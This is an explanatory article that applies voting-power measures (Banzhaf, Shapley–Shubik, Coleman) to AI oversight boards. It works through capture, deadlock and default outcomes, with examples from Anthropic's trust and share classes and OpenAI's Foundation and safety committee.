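# Voting Power Analysis for Designing Capture-Resistant AI Oversight Boards

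## What oversight boards are, and how they can be captured or deadlocked

An AI oversight board is a small body with formal power over an AI developer's decisions, or over who makes them. It may approve the release of a new model, order a running system withdrawn, or choose the company's directors. Its members decide by voting, and the voting rules, such as the number of seats, the number of members who must agree and how vacancies are filled, affect how easily an outsider can take control of the board and how easily the board can deadlock. Voting power analysis models these rules as a game to measure how much each member's vote matters to the result. Economists and political scientists developed it for legislatures, shareholder meetings and international organisations, but it applies to any body that decides by counting votes.

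### Four kinds of board

A trust that elects directors influences a company from outside through its appointments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that selects members of its board of directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, to the board.

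A safety committee works closer to the product and can delay or stop a release. It usually belongs to the company, often as a committee of the board of directors. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Safety committees with the power to stop a release exist to make this kind of decision.

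Company ethics boards are more varied, and most of them only advise. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, for example, advises the company's leadership, while Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram. The difference matters because a majority on an advisory board controls only the wording of the advice.

Public commissions get their powers from a statute, and governments appoint their members. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up in 1887 to regulate railways, is an early example. Much of the theory of capture began with commissions like it.

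### The choices a designer faces

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, groups the design decisions into five categories: the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources.

A board's responsibilities can include advising the directors, reviewing model releases or receiving reports from whistleblowers. An internal board gets information more easily, but senior management can disband it. An external board is more independent and can bind the company by contract. If the company breaks the contract, however, it faces only a claim for damages, and the board cannot force it to comply. A board's resources include money, information and outside expertise, and a company that supplies all of them can influence the board in ways that no voting rule prevents.

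A company that keeps the right to appoint members can steer the board over time, so Schuett and colleagues judge a board more independent if it picks its own future members. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a member's decisions. The boards they compared had between seven and 22 seats. Smaller boards reach agreement more easily, but one member's conflict of interest can affect their decisions more.

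They set out options for voting rules but don't recommend a particular threshold. A board can require more than half of the votes, two thirds, or all of them. It can count that share against all members or only against those present. On a board of ten, a simple majority is six votes if all members count, but four if only those present count and seven turn up. They call it natural to set the minimum attendance at the number of members who could form a majority. If a board of ten does this and counts only those present, six members make a valid meeting and four of them make a simple majority, so four people can commit the whole board.

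The paper's main warning is that if the required majority or attendance is too high, the board may be unable to adopt some decisions at all, which biases it toward inaction. This is right, but a low requirement also reduces the number of members an outsider has to win over.

### The vocabulary of votes, on a board of five

On a hypothetical board, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ewa have one vote each, and a motion passes if at least three of them vote yes. Three is the *threshold*, which the technical literature calls the quota. Only yes votes count toward the threshold, so an abstention has the same effect as a no.

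The *quorum* is the number of members who must be present for a vote to be valid. If the quorum is also three and only Ana, Ben and Chloe attend, they can hold a valid vote, but all three must agree to pass anything. If the quorum is four, Dev and Ewa can block every motion by both staying away, even when the other three are unanimous.

A *winning coalition* is a set of members whose yes votes are enough to carry a motion. Here any three or more of the five members form one, and there are ten possible trios. A *blocking coalition* is a set of members whose refusal is enough to stop a motion. With the quorum at three and everyone present, blocking a motion also takes three members, because if only two refuse, the other three can still pass it.

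Winning and blocking coalitions are the same size here only because of the numbers chosen. With a threshold of four, a winning coalition needs four members and a blocking coalition needs two. This makes approvals harder to buy but obstruction easier to buy, and every later choice of threshold involves the same tradeoff.

A member is *pivotal* if her vote changes the result, given how the others vote. Suppose a five-member board decides by majority, and Ana and Ben vote yes while Chloe and Dev vote no. Ewa is pivotal, since the motion passes with her vote and fails without it. If Chloe switches to yes, the motion passes however Ewa votes. If Ewa votes no, Ana, Ben and Chloe are each pivotal, because the motion fails if any one of them switches. If Ewa also votes yes, nobody is pivotal. All five members have equal votes, but whether a vote matters depends on how the others vote, so somebody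 who wants to sway the board will look for the members who are likely to be pivotal.

### What counts as capture

An oversight board is captured when an interest it was meant to check controls its decisions. The idea comes from research on public regulators. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as a result or process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

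Carpenter and Moss set a high standard of proof for capture. Anyone who alleges it should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that deliberate industry action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Evidence of a motive, or of a company benefiting from a decision, is not enough. In one of their examples, a telecommunications commissioner cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and later left for a vice-presidential post at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in that case but far from proved.

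The hardest part of the test for capture is identifying the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that the courts have upheld. For an oversight board, the nearest equivalent is the charter. If the charter forbids releases above a stated level of risk, and the board keeps approving them after the developer has tried to influence its members, there are grounds to investigate capture. A board that approves a bad model because it misread the evidence has also failed, but not through capture.

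Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but leave the public better off than it would be without the regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or wholly replaced. Counting votes also shows degrees of influence. An interest with two reliable allies on the board of five does not control the board, but it needs only one more vote for a majority instead of three.

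The evidence on how AI companies exert influence comes mostly from public policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They defined capture much as Carpenter and Moss do, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through particular channels, and asked which channels mattered most. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and standards people discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and selective control of information in 9.

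Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample was small and not random, it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and the interviews predate most of the rules now in force. The channels of influence that were most often named affect what decision-makers hear and believe but do not change the voting rules. No expert suggested that companies were then seeking capture through governance structures, which include methods such as starving an agency of funds. This is weak evidence about boards that a company sets up for itself, because the company may write the charter, pay the members and choose the first of them. The closest cases in the study are private bodies with regulatory functions, such as auditors and standards committees, whose independence several interviewees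 doubted.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found a similar emphasis using a different method in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent categories were influence over public discourse and knowledge, and the evasion or contested reading of existing law. News articles record what journalists notice, so such a count would rarely include quiet pressure on a committee member. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

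### Fast and slow, to approve and to obstruct

Capture can happen gradually, without anyone replacing a board's members, as their views shift through years of contact with the people they regulate. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older such a commission gets, he wrote, "the more inclined it will be found" to see things as the railways do. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by an interested party and does not show that the commission went that way. The letter is still useful as a description of how gradual capture works.

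Sudden capture happens when a majority of seats changes hands at once, because several terms end in the same month or the power to appoint passes to a new owner. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, directors who had dismissed the chief executive soon lost their own seats. Whether or not that was capture, it showed how quickly a board's membership can change. Remedies for sudden capture may do little against gradual capture, and vice versa. Staggered terms, for example, slow a takeover by appointment but offer weak protection against members who all drift in the same direction.

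A second difference is what the capturing interest wants from the board. Obtaining approvals requires a winning coalition, but obstruction requires only a blocking coalition, which is smaller on many boards. An interest can also obstruct without a vote. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that joins a standards-setting committee and repeatedly stalls the conversation. Only one of their interviewees raised this tactic, as something that might be happening in AI standards bodies, so the evidence that companies use it is thin.

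The older economic literature suggests that obstruction would be aimed at competitors. George Stigler, who gave capture theory its best-known form in 1971, argued that established firms acquire regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss contrast this with corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules that bind them. Corrosive capture looks more relevant to AI. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that were too weak or absent, and only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. A board that oversees a single developer also has no power to shut out that developer's rivals, though a public commission that licenses many developers does.

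### Deadlock and the default outcome

A board is deadlocked when it cannot reach the votes needed for any decision. The default outcome, which is whatever the charter prescribes if the board does not act, then stands. Suppose Ewa resigns from the board of five and the threshold stays at three. Ana and Ben want to release a model, Chloe and Dev want to withhold it, and neither side can pass a motion. This differs from a refusal, in which the board itself votes against release.

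So the harm of a deadlock depends on the default. The table assumes that all five board members are present and that the developer wants its model released.

| Motion before the board | Default outcome | Effect of a deadlock | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the release | Model withheld | A possibly safe and useful model stays off the market | Three yes votes |
| Halt the release | Model released | A possibly dangerous model reaches users | Three refusals |

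With all five seats filled, the developer must win three members, whether to obtain an approval or to defeat a halt. After Ewa's resignation, it still needs three votes for an approval, but two refusals can now defeat a halt. An empty seat helps whichever side prefers the default, so that side has a reason to keep it empty.

This also qualifies the warning by Schuett and colleagues about bias toward inaction. If a model can't be released until the board approves it, inaction is cautious and mainly hurts the developer and its customers. If the model is released unless the board objects within, say, 30 days, inaction is permissive. Two charters with identical voting thresholds can therefore fail in opposite directions. A single board may also have different defaults for different decisions. A failed vote on a new member can leave a seat empty, while a failed vote to shut down a running system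 leaves it running.

Resignations in protest can also leave a board unable to act. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of the Taser, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The board was only advisory. If it had held binding power and required a quorum of even three, the two remaining members could not have held a valid vote, and the default outcome would have applied.

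### The order of work

To guard against both capture and deadlock, a designer first writes the charter as a voting rule that specifies who votes on each motion, what threshold and quorum apply, and what happens if nobody acts. Many disputes about a board come from gaps in the charter, such as requiring a majority without saying whether absent members count.

A power index gives each member a single figure based on the number of situations in which that member is pivotal. Related measures describe how readily the board as a whole can act. No published study appears to have computed these indices for an AI oversight board, so any such figure is a new calculation that depends on its stated assumptions.

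Once the designer has a baseline, they can set the threshold, the quorum, any seats reserved for particular groups, and the appointment rules. These have to be chosen together, because a threshold that looks safe with every seat filled may give a veto to two members when one seat is empty. The designer then tests the design by giving some seats to members who always vote together and leaving others vacant, checking after each change who can force an approval, who can prevent one, and what happens when neither side can.

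## Turning a board's charter into a voting rule

Before calculating voting power, an analyst has to turn the charter's prose into a list with one line for each kind of decision. Most of the work is reading the documents and finding what they don't specify, and the arithmetic that follows is short.

The procedure has six steps:

1. List every body that votes, including any body that only appoints the members of another.
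2. List the seats on each body and who fills them.
3. List the types of decision each body can take, such as halting a release, electing a director or amending the charter.
4. Write down the threshold for each decision, and whether it counts all members or only those present.
5. Write down the default outcome.
6. Work out the smallest winning coalitions and the smallest blocking coalitions.

Suppose a safety board has seven members. Its charter lets the board halt a release by a two-thirds vote, lets the remaining members fill an empty seat by majority, and allows amendments if six members and the company agree. Two thirds of seven is about 4.7, so a halt takes five votes if the charter counts absent members in the total.

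| Decision | Who votes | Threshold | Default outcome | Smallest winning coalitions | Smallest blocking coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a release | Seven members | Five votes | Model released | Any five members | Any three members |
| Fill an empty seat | Six remaining members | Four votes | Seat stays empty | Any four members | Any three members |
| Amend the charter | Seven members and the company | Six members plus the company | Charter unchanged | Any six members with the company | Any two members, or the company alone |

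Few people drafting the rule on halts would describe it as letting three members release a model, but that is its effect.

### Simple games and their duals

Game theorists call each row of this table a *simple game*, which consists of a finite set N of players and a collection W of winning coalitions. All the players together must win, the empty coalition must lose, and a winning coalition must still win if more players join it. The last condition lets an analyst describe the whole game by its minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any one player left. The rule on halts has 21 of them, the number of ways to choose five members from seven.

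Every simple game has a *dual*, whose winning coalitions are the blocking coalitions of the original game. A coalition S blocks if the players outside it can't win on their own. In symbols, the dual's winning coalitions are W* = {S : N∖S is not in W}. Taking the dual twice gives back the original game.

The dual shows what an outsider needs when the default favours them. Suppose a model goes out unless the board halts it, and a halt needs h of n votes. If k members refuse, at most n − k can vote yes, so the halt fails whenever n − k is less than h. The smallest number of refusals that achieves this is

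n − h + 1.

If a seven-member board needs five votes to halt a release, any three members can block the halt. "Five of seven to halt" is therefore the same rule as "three of seven to release". If the charter sets the threshold as a share of all members, not just those present, the outsider's three allies can block a halt by not attending.

On a board of n members, the halt threshold and the number of refusals needed to block a halt always add up to n + 1, so each vote added to the threshold leaves the outsider with one fewer member to win over. On a board of seven, the outsider must win over four members if the halt threshold is four, two if it is six, and only one if a halt must be unanimous. When the default is to withhold the model, the outsider instead needs enough yes votes to meet the threshold, so a higher threshold makes the outsider's task harder. Requiring a "supermajority on safety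 decisions" may therefore strengthen or weaken a board, depending on the default.

Under a simple majority with an odd number of members, the game is its own dual. On a seven-member board, any four members can pass or block a motion, so if everyone votes yes or no, one side can always get its way. Under the two-thirds rule, a 4–3 split leaves neither side with the five votes needed to pass a motion.

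A rule that counts only the members present can't be written as a single simple game, because the winning coalitions change with attendance. The analyst has to write a separate game for each set of members who might attend.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

At Anthropic, votes belong to classes of shares as well as to people. The company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its initial public offering, on 26 October. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed, so the share structure planned for after the offering is now in force.

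| Class | Main holders | Votes on general matters | Special voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | None |
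| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | None | Yes |

General matters include the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders' company, the Founder LLC, can decide any such matter that needs more than half of the votes by itself, because all the other shareholders together have only 49.9%. Theorists call a player whose vote can never change the result a *dummy*, and every other shareholder is one on these votes. Even an investor who bought every Class A share on the market would have zero power over them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

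The size of a financial stake is therefore a poor guide to voting power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. They may have influence through their contracts to buy shares from Anthropic and sell it computing capacity, but a voting game doesn't capture that influence.

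If a matter needed two thirds of all votes, the Founder LLC could still block it alone but could no longer pass it alone. To pass it, the LLC would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A votes.

The zero also depends on agreement among the founders. The Founder LLC has seven members, and a majority of them decides how to cast its votes. If no majority agrees, Lichtenberg explains, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shares, so the Class A holders decide the matter. Seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but six would tie in 20 of the 64 ways they could vote. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote today, and two could do so if only three remained. These counts are calculated from the filing's rules, on the assumption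 that a tie counts as a failure to agree.

### How three trustees can reach a board majority

The general vote fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board of directors, and the trust has had the right to elect the other four since February 2026, according to Zinner. So the trust and the Founder LLC together choose every director.

Voting theorists describe such an arrangement as a *two-tier* game. People vote in the lower tier to fill seats, and whoever holds those seats votes in the upper tier. To combine the tiers, the analyst takes each set of people, works out which appointing bodies it controls, adds up the seats those bodies fill, and checks whether they are enough to win in the upper tier. This requires an assumption about how directors vote, and the simplest is that they vote as the body that chose them would like.

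The trust has five positions, as set out in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, Zinner reports. Suppose they elect directors by majority too, and that the board decides by majority. The steps are then:

1. Any three of the five trustees control the trust's vote.
2. The trust's vote fills four of the seven board seats.
3. Four votes carry any majority decision of the board.

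The smallest winning coalitions are the ten possible groups of three trustees, none of which includes a founder. A majority is still three with one trustee position vacant, as it was when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The founders' company fills three seats, but under these assumptions those seats carry no voting power, because the other four always outvote them.

An outsider targeting the directors themselves would have to win over four people, one more than by going through the trust. The trust route takes fewer people because one small panel fills several seats. If four separate five-member trusts each elected one director, the outsider would need three trustees in each, or 12 people in all.

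Power in a two-tier game can also jump. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the original plan gave the trust one of five board seats, then two, and eventually three. If the trust's directors and the other directors had each voted as a bloc, the trust would have had no power with one or two seats and complete control of majority votes with three.

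Real directors may not vote as the trust wishes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They therefore influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. If all seven directors vote independently, any four can form a majority, so the three chosen by the founders need to persuade only one of the trust's four. The trustees' actual power lies somewhere between this case and full control. It is probably closer to full control if they are willing to remove a director who disappoints them, and weaker if they leave directors alone after appointing them.

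### The seat that makes the majority

One of the trust's four seats comes with an extra check, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch's account of the filing. When the trust nominates this "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote.

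Filling the designated seat is thus a separate game with three players: the trust, the committee and the employees. If the employees can approve a nominee whom the committee has refused, the smallest winning coalitions are the trust with the committee and the trust with the employees. The trust can block an appointment alone because only it can nominate, and the committee and the employees can block one together.

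This leaves the trust and the Founder LLC each sure of three seats, so the designated director may be pivotal whenever the two groups disagree. An outsider who has won three trustees can't count on a board majority unless the committee or the employees accept the new director. The check therefore protects against sudden capture of the trust. But it also gives the company's own people a say over the seat the trust needs for a majority, which is a drawback if the board is meant to check the company itself.

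Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. The designated seat is one way they could do this, if they can win a vote in the nominating committee. They have at least one place on it, held by Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). But one member doesn't control a committee unless it is very small or the other members tend to follow her. Boards also usually choose their own committees. If a simple majority of directors can replace the committee's members, a trust that already has four loyal directors can replace any members who oppose it before it next needs the committee's approval.

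None of this settles who has the final say on releasing a model, and Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus doesn't make it clear either. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. A majority of two is both members, so either one could block a release if the committee had to approve it, or block a halt if the committee had to vote for one. The number of members needed to block a halt is n − h + 1, which here is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

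### OpenAI's Foundation and its two keys

OpenAI runs its business through a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. OpenAI set out this arrangement in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), signed when it restructured in October 2025.

Only the Foundation's board can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps these powers as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. (These are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares.) If the Foundation's board acts by majority, just over half of its members can fill every seat on the corporation's board, whereas a majority of Anthropic's trustees can fill at most four of seven.

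The corporation also needs the Foundation's written approval for certain major steps, including changing its stated mission, selling material assets and creating new shares that carry votes for directors. Either the corporation or the Foundation can therefore block these steps. This protects against a corporate board that has drifted away from the Foundation, but it does little if an outsider has captured the Foundation's board, because that board appoints the corporation's board.

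The Attorney General has no vote, but the Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to actions including a change of control or a change to the mission. This right to notice gives the Attorney General no voting power, since no losing coalition becomes winning when the Attorney General joins it. It does give the state time to investigate, and the memorandum lets the state take a dispute to court. An analyst should record such rights next to the voting rule and leave them out of the power calculation.

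### The safety committee's power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the directors and committee members may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Because this duty restricts only their reasons for voting, it doesn't change how their votes are counted.

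The memorandum does not specify the committee's size or voting rule, but it requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and not on the corporation's. If the committee has four members and needs a majority of all of them to act, a halt takes three votes, and any two members can block it. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and shows the votes the developer would need if the committee had to approve each release. It assumes that the developer wants to release the model.

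| Committee members | Refusals the developer needs to prevent a halt | Yes votes the developer needs for an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Two | Two |
| Four | Two | Three |
| Five | Three | Three |
| Six | Three | Four |
| Seven | Four | Four |

If a committee of three decides by majority, adding a fourth member raises the votes needed for a halt from two to three, but two members can still block it. Adding a sixth member to a committee of five also makes a halt harder to pass without making it harder to block. A committee that decides by majority and whose main power is to halt should therefore have an odd number of members.

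The applicable column depends on the default outcome when a vote fails, and the memorandum supports either default. Besides the power to halt, it provides for "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, which a contract between the corporation and the Foundation is to establish. On a committee of four, a 2–2 split would block the model's release under an approval right but allow it under a power to halt.

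Under OpenAI's usual process, the committee's role looks more like a power to step in. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release. On that reading, a release approved by the chief executive goes ahead unless the committee acts. If two members of a four-person committee refused to act, the chief executive's decision would stand.

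The memorandum protects the committee's powers better than its membership. OpenAI commits to preserving the committee's authority to halt releases, and the Foundation must notify the Attorney General before any material change to that authority. But the memorandum has no rule on who sits on the committee, apart from the chair, so a captured Foundation board could perhaps replace its members without changing its powers. In a two-tier analysis, the threshold for capture would then be a majority of the Foundation's board, even if the committee itself looks hard to capture.

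### Gaps in the documents, and what they change

Each of these results depends on at least one rule that the company hasn't clearly published. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust was not public in early October 2026. A separate voting agreement was also not public. The trust appears to be a party to that agreement, which might bind it to choose directors in certain ways. The post suggested that Anthropic might publish both as part of the offering. If shareholders have any power to end the trust, loops expects it to be in the trust agreement.

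The board's full size is not always the right number to use in a voting rule. One of the trust's four board seats was empty in October, and the company's earlier certificate of incorporation allowed the chief executive to break ties.

The practical way to deal with a gap is to run the calculation under each plausible rule and see whether the answer changes.

| Open point | Assumption used above | What changes if it is wrong |
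|---|---|---|
| Trustees' threshold for electing Anthropic's directors | Three of five | At four of five, an outsider needs four trustees to fill seats, but only two to stop an election |
| Employees' role in a dispute over the designated director | They can approve the trust's nominee | If they can choose a director themselves, they may fill the pivotal seat without the trust |
| Agreements that bind the trust | The trust chooses its directors freely | If the trust has promised a seat to someone else's candidate, it has fewer than four seats to give |
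| Final say over Anthropic's releases | Management decides and the board supervises it | If the board must approve releases, its four-vote majority applies directly; if its two-member safety committee must, either member can refuse |
| Size and voting rule of OpenAI's safety committee | Four members, with a majority of all of them needed | If the rule counts only those present and three attend, two votes are enough to halt a release |
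| Default outcome before OpenAI's safety committee | The release goes ahead unless the committee halts it | If the committee must approve, the developer needs three of four members instead of two |

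## Calculating each member's voting power

Once a charter has been expressed as a voting game, an analyst can calculate each member's power by counting the situations in which that member is pivotal. The main measures differ in which situations they count and what total they divide by. The figures for oversight boards below are new calculations. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that every member attends, has one vote and votes either yes or no.

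### The Banzhaf measure

Lionel Penrose published the oldest measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. For a given member of a board of n people, the *Banzhaf measure* takes three steps:

1. List every way the other members could vote. There are 2^(n − 1) of these.
2. Count the cases in which the motion passes if the member votes yes and fails if the member votes no. This count is usually written η.
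3. Divide the count by the total.

Banzhaf measure = η / 2^(n − 1)

Suppose a board of seven needs five votes to pass a motion. The six other members can vote in 64 ways. A member's vote changes the outcome only if exactly four of the six vote yes, and there are 15 ways to choose four people from six. The member's voting power is therefore 15/64, or about 0.234.

A member's voting power is the probability that the member is pivotal if each of the others votes by flipping a fair coin. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, explains that the coin flip reflects each member's right to vote either way and is not a prediction of how people behave. The result therefore describes the voting rule, not the people on the board.

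The contest over Anthropic's designated director has unequal players. Suppose again that the trust needs the agreement of either the board's nominating committee or the employees. Those two can respond to a nominee in four ways, and the trust is pivotal in all but the one where both refuse. The committee is pivotal in only one case out of four, when the trust says yes and the employees say no. The same is true of the employees, with the roles reversed. The measures are therefore 0.75 for the trust and 0.25 for each of the others.

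Many studies divide each figure by the sum for all members, so that the results add up to 1. This *normalised Banzhaf index* gives the trust 60% and the other two 20% each. It is convenient for comparing members, but it is no longer a probability.

### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different count in 1954. Members join a coalition one at a time, in a random order, and the pivotal member is the one whose arrival turns it from losing to winning. A member's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all orders in which that member is pivotal:

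Shapley–Shubik index = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every losing coalition that would win if the member joined, and s is the number of people in that coalition. Those s people can arrive in s! orders, and the people who come after the pivotal member can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders.

The three players in the contest over the designated director can join a coalition in six orders. The trust is pivotal in the four orders in which it comes second or third. In the other two, it comes first and whoever comes second is pivotal. The trust's index is therefore 2/3, and the committee and the employees have 1/6 each.

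On a board of seven with equal votes and a threshold of five, the fifth member to join is always pivotal. Each member comes fifth in one seventh of the orders, so everyone's index is 1/7. If the threshold rises to six, the sixth member to join is pivotal and the index is still 1/7. The normalised Banzhaf index is also 1/7 at every threshold, so neither index can help a designer choose a threshold for a board with equal votes.

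### Coleman's measures, and what a higher threshold does

The sociologist James Coleman proposed measures that do respond to the threshold. He set them out for the RAND Corporation in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) and published them in a book in 1971. If ω is the number of winning coalitions, they are:

- Power to act = ω / 2^n. This belongs to the board as a whole and is the share of all possible coalitions that win.
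- Power to prevent = η / ω. This is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member left.
- Power to initiate = η / (2^n − ω). This is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined.

A board of seven has 128 possible coalitions, counting the empty one. The table gives the results for each threshold from a simple majority to unanimity.

| Threshold | Winning coalitions | Cases in which a member is pivotal | Power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Banzhaf measure |
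|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 29 | 15 | 0.227 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.234 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 0.063 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.094 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

A higher threshold gives each member more power to stop a motion because winning coalitions have fewer votes to spare. At a threshold of four, a winning coalition can have up to three more members than it needs, so the motion often still passes if one leaves. At six, seven of the eight winning coalitions have exactly six members, and any of the six can defeat the motion by leaving. Under unanimity, any member can defeat it.

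A higher threshold also gives each member less power to initiate action, because most losing coalitions are more than one vote short. At a threshold of four, 35 of the 64 losing coalitions need one more vote. At six, only 21 of the 120 losing coalitions do, and a given member could join only six of those.

Leech shows that a member's Banzhaf measure equals twice the power to prevent multiplied by the power to act. When the threshold rises from four to five, the power to prevent grows by about two thirds, but the power to act falls by more than half, so the Banzhaf measure falls. An analyst who reported only the Banzhaf measure would conclude that members had lost power and would miss their increased ability to block.

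The default outcome determines who benefits from that ability. If a halt needs five votes, an ally of the developer has a power of 0.52 to prevent it, while a member who wants a halt has a power of only 0.15 to initiate it.

Coleman's measures also work for thresholds below half the votes, which many theorists exclude. Leech's example is a fire alarm that any one person can raise. If any one of seven members could halt a release, each would have a power to initiate of 1 and a power to prevent of 1/127, and the board's power to act would be 0.992.

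### Why votes are not power

In 1964, the six members of the Board of Supervisors in Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it, since together they had at least 59. The other three members had 25 votes between them, which could bring one of the larger members to at most 56, so they could never change a result. Each of the three larger members had a Banzhaf measure of 0.5. The other three had a measure of zero, including the member for North Hempstead, who had 21 votes.

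Banzhaf used this case to argue that weighted voting doesn't work as people expect, and his argument drew the courts' attention. In 1967, New York's highest court ruled that a representative's power to affect legislation must roughly match the population represented, as de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*. The court also required boards with weighted votes to produce computer analyses of their plans. Nassau County's later plan, described in the New York Supreme Court's *Franklin v. Krause* (1972), gave North Hempstead, with 16.5% of the population, 13.0% of the power on majority votes and 20.8% on two-thirds votes. Oyster Bay, with 23.1% of the population, had the same power as North Hempstead on two-thirds votes.

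Votes are a poor guide to power because very different allocations of votes can produce the same game. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) gives the example of three players with eight, seven and two votes and a threshold of nine. Any two of them can win together, so all three have equal power. According to *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019), three players can form only five different weighted games if the threshold is above half, not counting games that differ only in which player is which.

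The International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows the same effect on a larger scale. Its Board of Governors has 191 member countries, whose votes depend mainly on their financial contributions. Most decisions need half of the votes, and some important ones need 85%. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) calculated the normalised Banzhaf index of every country at both thresholds.

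| Country | Share of votes | Share of power at 50% | Share of power at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.05% | 2.58% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.84% | 2.90% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.90% |
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% |

At a 50% threshold, the United States has more power than would be proportional to its votes, and the other large countries have less. At 85%, the United States can block any decision alone because it holds more than 15% of the votes, even though it appears to have no more power than Japan or Germany. In Leech's analysis of earlier IMF data, every measure he calculated for the largest members at 85% was close to zero except the US power to prevent, which was 1. While negotiating the IMF's rules for Britain in 1943, John Maynard Keynes warned that a high threshold would limit changes the Americans wanted as much as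 it would help them stop changes they opposed.

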